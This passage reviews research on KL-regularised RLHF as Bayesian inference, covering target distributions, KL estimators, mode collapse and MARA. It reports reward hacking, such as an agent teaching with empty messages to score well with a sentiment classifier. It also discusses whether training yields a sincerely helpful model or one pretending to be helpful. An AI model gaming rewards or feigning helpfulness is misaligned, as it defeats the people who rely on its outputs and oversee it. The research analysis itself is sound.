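The main practical lesson Korbak and colleagues draw is to separate modelling, which means choosing the target distribution, from inference, which means producing samples that follow it. Modelling fails if the reward misstates what people want, and inference can still fail if the target is sound but too hard to approximate. Stating what people want is difficult. Korbak and colleagues cite two RLHF projects in which labellers agreed with one another on only 68% and 72% of comparisons.

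The exponential of a reward is only one way to build a target. Suppose the sole requirement is that a model never curses. Let b(x) be 1 if a text is free of curses and 0 if it contains one. The target is then

π*(x) = π0(x) b(x) / Z

If 2% of the reference model's texts contain a curse, Z is 0.98. The clean texts each become about 1.02 times as probable, so their relative probabilities do not change. This involves no pseudo-likelihood, because being free of curses is a real property of a text.

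The simplest way to sample from this target is rejection sampling, which means generating a text, discarding it if it contains a curse, and trying again. This is exact and needs no training. It also works with a graded reward if one accepts each text with probability exp((r − r_max)/β), where r_max is the highest possible reward. In the three-answer example, this takes about 4 attempts per accepted answer at β = 1 and about 18 at β = 0.25. Rare properties take many more attempts. "Vampire" appeared in about 9 of every 100,000 texts from the original GPT-2, so requiring the word would take about 11,000 attempts per accepted text.

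Other decoding methods adjust the next-token probabilities during generation. On the Bayesian view, all of these methods are alternatives to fine-tuning because they approximate the same kind of target distribution. Fine-tuning does most of its extra computation once, during training, whereas decoding methods repeat it for every text. Researchers can also use sampling to check whether a target is desirable before they train a model on it.

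Khalifa and colleagues' Generative Distributional Control (GDC) separates the two steps of defining a target distribution and training a model to approximate it. The user first states what proportion of texts should have some property. The target is the distribution that meets this requirement while staying as close as possible to the original model in KL divergence. In one test, 7.4% of the original model's biographies were about women, and the requirement was 50%. The target therefore multiplies the odds that a biography is about a woman by about 12.5. Training raised the share to about 36%.

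KL-regularised reinforcement learning could have the same target if the designer gave each biography of a woman a reward of 2.53β, because exp(2.53) ≈ 12.5. GDC calculates that number from the desired proportion. Without the KL penalty, any positive reward would make 100% the optimal share of women.

GDC's second step minimises the forward divergence, KL(π*, πθ), whereas RLHF minimises the reverse. GDC samples texts, weights them according to their probability under the target, and trains the model to make the heavily weighted ones more likely. Fan shows that a familiar form of supervised fine-tuning, which draws answers from the reference model and weights each one by exp(r/β), does the same for the RLHF target.

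Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues show that GDC does not maximise the reward π*(x)/πθ(x), although its updates resemble reinforcement learning with that reward. That reward's average over the model's own texts is 1 for any model that can produce every text in the target, so training cannot increase it.

### Does divergence minimisation explain RLHF's success?

Korbak and colleagues conclude that RLHF succeeds because it minimises a divergence. Their "double dissociation" argument is that maximising reward alone leads to collapse, while GDC works well by minimising a divergence without maximising reward. RLHF can still be described as reward maximisation, but only with the reward r(x) + β[log π0(x) − log πθ(x)], which depends on the model being trained. Reinforcement learning offers no reason to choose that reward, and they suggest that reinforcement learning may be the wrong framework for aligning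 language models.

A control experiment by Khalifa and colleagues supports part of this. They trained one model to maximise π0(x) b(x), the target probability before normalisation. This reward already favours texts that the original model finds likely, so repeating "Vampire" should earn little reward. But the model produced the same sentence, rules text from a trading card game, in all 10,000 samples. Including the prior in the reward did not keep the samples varied. The objective also had to reward spreading probability over many texts, which the −log πθ term in the KL penalty does.

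In the same experiments, when RLHF with the KL penalty was given a reward for "very positive" texts, two sentences made up 80% of the samples, although the "Vampire" samples stayed varied. The optimum of RLHF's objective is the right distribution, but training is not guaranteed to reach it.

GDC drops reward maximisation as a procedure, but its target still includes the user's preference, as b(x) or a required proportion. Without that preference, the target would be the reference model itself, which is fluent and varied but no better at what people asked for. The argument therefore bears on why RLHF can keep a model's fluency and variety, but it doesn't show that the reward is unimportant. People prefer the tuned model largely because of what the reward adds.

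For KL-regularised RLHF, the two explanations differ partly in wording. J and −β KL(πθ, π*) differ by a constant, so any change to the policy changes both by the same amount. The experiments suggest that a good objective needs the prior, the preference and a term that rewards spreading probability across outputs. But they used GPT-2 with chosen words, word lists and automatic classifiers, so applying the conclusion to assistants trained on human judgements is an extrapolation.

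### The square-root pattern and the choice of β

Korbak and colleagues admit two gaps in their Bayesian account. First, it did not explain why expected reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the reference model throughout RLHF training, a regularity that Yuntao Bai and colleagues reported in 2022.

The formula for π* does produce a square root in one simple case. Suppose that rewards under the reference model follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Reweighting by exp(r/β) shifts the average reward up by σ²/β and leaves the spread unchanged. The KL divergence of the target from the reference model is then σ²/(2β²), so

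gain in expected reward = σ √(2 KL)

A divergence of 2 gives a gain of 2σ, and a gain of 4σ takes a divergence of 8. This calculation describes the best possible trade-off as β varies. Bai and colleagues observed models partway through training, which may not achieve that trade-off, so the calculation makes the pattern less surprising but doesn't fully explain it.

The second gap is that the Bayesian view offers little guidance on choosing settings such as β. It gives the exact target distribution for each value of β but no reason to prefer one. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues make the same complaint, calling β a setting "without a clear meaning". In GDC the user picks a proportion and the method computes the weights, whereas in RLHF the developer picks β and finds out afterwards what distribution results.

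## Do trained models match the posterior, and is it a good target?

RLHF reaches its target distribution only if each training update follows the slope of J. Training software cannot compute the KL penalty exactly, so it estimates the penalty from texts the model has just written. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, examined four common ways of doing this and found that three give the wrong slope.

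### Wrong slopes from correct estimates

Two estimators of the divergence are widely used. For each token, let ρ be the reference model's probability divided by the trained model's. K1 is −log ρ, and K3 is ρ − 1 − log ρ. Both equal the true divergence on average, but K3 usually varies less from one sample to the next.

The slope is harder to get right because changing the model's parameters changes both the estimate for any given text and which texts the model writes. Software that subtracts the estimate from the reward captures only the change in which texts the model writes, while software that puts the estimate in the loss, the formula it differentiates directly, captures only the change in the estimate.

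A coin shows how much this matters. Let the reference model be a fair coin and the trained model a coin with 90% heads. The divergence is 0.368, and it rises at a rate of log 9 ≈ 2.20 as the probability of heads goes up. The four combinations give these slopes:

| Estimator and place | Slope for the coin | Language model training |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | 2.20 (correct) | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | 0 | Often unstable |
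| K3 in the loss | 4.44 | Stable |
| K3 in the reward | −2.25 | Collapse |

A positive slope pulls the coin back towards fair. K1 in the loss has no pull on average and only adds noise. K3 in the loss gives the slope of the forward divergence, so it pulls in the right direction but leads to a different optimum. GRPO, a popular algorithm for training reasoning models, uses K3 in the loss. K3 in the reward pushes the coin further from fair.

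The last column comes from runs in which Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics questions with checkable answers. With K3 in the reward, training collapsed partly or completely at every β they tried. Of the two stable versions, the one with the correct slope did better. At β = 0.05, its average relative gains with Qwen were 6% on mathematics and 19% on college science questions, which were not in the training. With Llama, the gains were 16% and 4%.

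These scores measure accuracy, and a model can become more accurate without getting closer to π*. Raising β lowered accuracy, and in a separate test on code, the runs with no penalty did best. The penalty helped when the model trained on texts from an older copy of itself, as large asynchronous systems do to save time. None of the four versions of the penalty has the correct gradient in that setting, but the two stable ones prevented the instability seen without a penalty.

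Some software clips the log ratio log[πθ(x)/π0(x)] at a threshold to control noise, which adds another error. With a cap of 5, a text that has become 150 times as likely gets the same penalty as one that has become a million times as likely, so raising its probability further adds no penalty. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, prove bounds in which more data reduces the sampling noise but not the mismatch from clipping.

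### Training without the penalty

Many recent recipes have no KL penalty to a reference model, and Lambert lists several in *Lecture 10*, a 2026 lecture on regularisation. The developers of GLM-5 removed the penalty to speed up learning, and Moonshot AI's recipes from Kimi K2 to K3 don't use a reference model. Lambert and colleagues tried a small penalty when training TMax, an agent that works in a computer terminal. The penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so they set β to zero. In long tasks with many tool calls, the more pressing problem is that the model being trained drifts from the copy that generates the texts, and developers now control that drift instead.

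Korbak and colleagues' equivalence does not cover these recipes, because it requires β to be positive. But as β goes to zero, π* approaches the reference model conditioned on the highest reward, which for checkable tasks means conditioned on a correct answer. Of all policies that are always correct, this conditioned model is the closest to the reference model in KL divergence. Lambert cites evidence that reinforcement learning on a model's own texts tends to find solutions close to the original model even without a penalty. If it always found the closest correct policy, training without a penalty would still perform a Bayesian update.

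Trained models are unlikely to match the posterior perfectly. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) analyses an idealised learner that chooses among whole answers and follows the slope of expected reward. Each answer's update is proportional to its current probability, so common answers gain faster than rare ones that earn the same reward. Suppose two correct answers start at 25% and 5%, and wrong answers make up the other 70%. Conditioning on correctness would keep the ratio between the two correct answers at 5 to 1. The idealised learner increases it to about 60 to 1 by the time wrong answers have fallen to 1%.

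Sinha and colleagues correct this by dividing each answer's reward by how often the answer appears in the current batch, which makes the final probabilities proportional to the rewards. On a two-dimensional grid with several equally good end points, standard GRPO settled on one of them even with an entropy bonus, while the corrected version covered them all.

### How much variety does the target contain?

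A perfectly trained model could still produce little variety, because π* itself may contain little. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, compare two answers under the target. The ratio of their probabilities is

π*(x)/π*(y) = [ π0(x)/π0(y) ] × exp( (r(x) − r(y)) / β )

If the reference model finds two answers equally likely and one earns 0.1 more reward, then at β = 0.001, a value in common use, the target makes the higher-reward answer about 10^43 times as probable. A difference that small may be just noise in the reward model.

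Answers with equal reward keep their prior ratio whatever β is, so two correct answers with priors of 0.25 and 0.05 stay at 5 to 1. Lowering β only shifts probability from wrong answers to correct ones.

When the rarer of two answers has the higher reward, β determines which is more probable under the target. They are equally probable when β equals the difference in reward divided by the logarithm of the prior ratio. For answers B and C in the earlier three-answer example, this value is 1/log 5 ≈ 0.62, so B is more probable above it and C below it. In a simulation with 100 possible outputs, GX-Chen and colleagues predicted a switch at β = 0.132, and the trained policy switched between 0.15 and 0.10.

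Many researchers attribute the loss of variety to the reverse KL divergence, as in Levine's example of a policy with only one peak. GX-Chen and colleagues reply that language models are flexible enough to represent several peaks, so the shape of the target matters more than the direction of the KL divergence. Replacing the reverse KL penalty with a forward one changes the target's formula, but answers with equal reward still have the same relative probabilities as under the prior.

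In their simplest language model experiment, they asked Qwen2.5-3B for a random integer, 1 or 2, and gave a reward of 1 for either number in the correct format. They varied β and the random seed, and all but one of the standard runs ended up producing only one of the two numbers, usually 1, which the original model already favoured.

The target explains only part of this. It preserves the original model's preference for 1 but doesn't strengthen it, and it cannot explain a run that settles on 2. The feedback that Sinha and colleagues describe is a plausible cause of the rest. The penalty may be too weak to counteract that feedback at such small values of β.

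The remedy that GX-Chen and colleagues propose, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), changes the target. It takes every answer in a batch whose reward passes a threshold and picks the one the reference model finds most likely, the anchor z. Each good answer y then receives the reward

r(z) + β log[ π0(z)/π0(y) ]

The added term cancels the prior, so all good answers have the same probability under the new target. For the pair with priors of 0.25 and 0.05, each with a reward of 1, the rarer answer's reward rises to 1.40 at β = 0.25 and to 1.0016 at β = 0.001. In the number experiment, many MARA runs produced 1 and 2 about equally often.

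They also trained Qwen3-1.7B on open-ended chat requests. They scored it with the reward model used in training and with a second one, and counted how many functionally different answers it gave to the same request. RLOO in the table is another standard algorithm.

| Training | Training reward | Second reward model | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.94 | 1.17 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 14.80 | 1.32 | 3.96 |
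| RLOO | 15.56 | 1.28 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse penalty | 15.42 | 1.45 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward penalty | 15.33 | 1.60 | 4.62 |

The counts of distinct answers have a standard error of about 0.25, so only the last row stands out. On a measure of how much the answers differ in meaning, none of the trained models matched the original, and MARA did no better than the standard methods. In a drug design task, MARA found slightly more unique high-scoring molecules than a standard method (6,834 against 6,569), but its molecules were no more varied in overall structure.

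On the Bayesian view, the prior also carries information about which of two acceptable texts is more natural. MARA discards this information for every text above the threshold, so it depends more heavily on the reward and the threshold being right.

Korbak and colleagues credited the KL penalty with preserving the original model's variety. The penalty does this when β is large compared with the differences in reward, but often not at the small values many developers use. The result still supports Korbak and colleagues' advice to choose the target distribution explicitly. GX-Chen and colleagues also treat regularised reinforcement learning as matching a target distribution, which MARA changes.

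### Simple behaviour that people would never show

The Bayesian account treats the reference model as a trustworthy prior. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) question this in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* for reference models that learned by imitating people. They worry that the reward may be slightly wrong, so that behaviour with a nearly perfect score is bad. The KL penalty is supposed to prevent such behaviour by keeping the agent close to what people would do.

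But the penalty keeps the agent close to the imitator, which doesn't guarantee that the agent is close to the people. Suppose people never take some harmful action, and the imitator, which cannot be certain of this, gives it a probability of 1%. The divergence of the people from the imitator is only about 0.01. An agent that copies the imitator exactly pays no penalty, yet its divergence from the people is infinite.

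Their main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian predictor that considers every computable hypothesis about how people act and gives shorter programs more weight. For any hypothesis that fits the data so far, there is a second that makes the same predictions until something happens that has never happened before, and from then on predicts actions that pursue reward almost perfectly. The data cannot distinguish the two, so the second has less weight only because its program is longer. If the extra instructions take 20 bits, its weight is lower by a factor of about a million.

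Once the event happens, the predictor must therefore give the reward-seeking behaviour at least a millionth of its probability. An agent can switch to that behaviour with a total KL divergence of about 14 nats (units based on natural logarithms), however long it then acts. More data about people helps very little, since simple but unprecedented events keep occurring. The divergence is smallest for simple behaviour, and reward-seeking takes few instructions to describe.

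Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument with Mixtral-8x7B, a language model without instruction tuning. Mixtral played a student in a conversation, and a trained agent played the teacher. Mixtral was also the agent's reference model. The agent was rewarded for how positive the student's replies were, as scored by an automatic classifier. A fixed penalty was hard to tune, so they gave the agent a strict KL budget of 10 or 20 nats per 256-token episode. In the simplest case, maximising reward within a budget leads to the same kind of target as RLHF, and the size of the budget determines β.

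With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to send empty messages. The student's replies were then empty too, and the classifier scored each one as neutral, at 0.5. The teacher used most of its budget at the start to establish this pattern, and continuing it used almost none. It also switched from double to single line spacing, which fit more empty replies into the episode. With 10 nats, the teacher did the same only some of the time.

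In pairwise comparisons of transcripts, GPT-3.5-turbo judged the original model's teaching better than the 10-nat agent's 84.7% of the time and better than the 20-nat agent's 88.7% of the time. Cohen and colleagues note that a budget of 10 nats roughly allows behaviour with a prior probability of 1 in 22,000. They doubt that even 1 in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps responding to a student with silence, so the agent had probably moved further from human behaviour than its budget suggests.

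Longer episodes with the same total budget did not weaken the effect. Empty replies were about as frequent as in shorter episodes at 10 nats and more frequent at 20, although the average divergence per token was lower. A small penalty per token can therefore be falsely reassuring, because a lasting change of behaviour depends on the total divergence.

A better reward would have scored silence lower, so the reward is also at fault. But developers rely on the penalty because rewards have faults. Cohen and colleagues also note that no real system performs ideal Bayesian prediction over all programs, and that current models are too weak to show the failure the theorem describes. The experiment also did not test whether near-optimal behaviour is usually simple, because silence is simple whatever reward it earns.

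The proposed alternative is a pessimistic imitator. It keeps a set of plausible hypotheses about how people act and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If three hypotheses give an action 30%, 20% and 0.1%, the imitator gives it 0.1%. These minimum probabilities usually add up to less than one, and the imitator requests help from a person with the remaining probability. As long as the set includes the true hypothesis, the imitator never gives an action more probability than people do, so an agent that stays within a KL budget of the imitator is also within that budget of the people. Nobody has a practical way to compute such an imitator for a language model. It would also have to interrupt its work to request help, and it might rule out useful actions that no person would think of.

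### A conditioned predictor or the best answer?

In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) give a safety reason to want the posterior. They treat a pretrained model as a predictor of what text would appear in the world, and hope to get useful work from it by conditioning it on suitable situations, such as a careful researcher writing up a result. In the section *Interactions with other approaches*, they ask whether RLHF also produces a conditioned predictor or instead an agent with its own aims. If Korbak and colleagues' result held in practice, the KL penalty would help ensure that RLHF produces a conditioned predictor.

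It is still hard to know what the model has been conditioned on. Rewarding helpful text could produce a model that predicts "a very helpful AI" or one that predicts "an AI pretending to be helpful". If both would write the same answers during training, they earn the same rewards, so the update leaves their relative odds unchanged, as it does for equally rewarded answers. If the original model considers a sincere author ten times as likely as a pretender, the odds are still ten to one after the update, at any β. The feedback provides no evidence about which one is writing, and the two could behave differently once the situation changes.

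Hubinger and colleagues suggest using rewards with a clear meaning, such as the logarithm of a person's estimate of the probability that a text has some property. Where that is impossible, a bounded reward limits the size of the update. They also doubt that the penalty has to be explicit, citing experiments by Leo Gao and colleagues. In those experiments, models trained with an explicit penalty scored higher on the learned reward at a given divergence than models trained without one, but no higher on the true reward. Stopping training early may restrain the model about as well, although Hubinger and colleagues don't think the formal result covers that case.

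They see the loss of variety after RLHF as a warning that trained models may differ from the posterior in other ways too. But they think the loss may also help, because pretrained models spread their probability so widely that they sometimes write things no person would, which is a drawback in a model meant to predict people.

Korbak also presented the Bayesian argument in an online post, and some readers rejected its premise that collapse onto the best output is a fault. They argued that the best action is usually not random, so a model should give the answer that looks best given the information it has. Someone who wants ten different answers, they said, should reward each answer for differing from the previous ones. They saw no reason to treat ordinary web text as the right standard of variety. In their view, the KL penalty is a practical device that keeps the model exploring and stops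 it from changing faster than the reward model can follow.

The reply in the same discussion was that nobody has a perfect reward model. A Bayesian would not trust the reward blindly. Web text already reflects much of what people know and value, so it is easier to use a reward model to adjust a model trained on it than to specify good behaviour from scratch.

Whether the posterior is a good target therefore depends largely on how good the reward is. A proof or program that passes a sound check is correct however unlikely it was under the reference model, so the readers' case is strong there. Lambert explains the penalty's decline similarly: models exploit checkable rewards much less than they exploit learned reward models. For honesty, tact or good advice, the reward is a rough estimate of what people want, and the prior supplies information that the estimate lacks. Rewarding variety directly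 doesn't remove the need for that information, since a model can vary its answers by making some of them worse.
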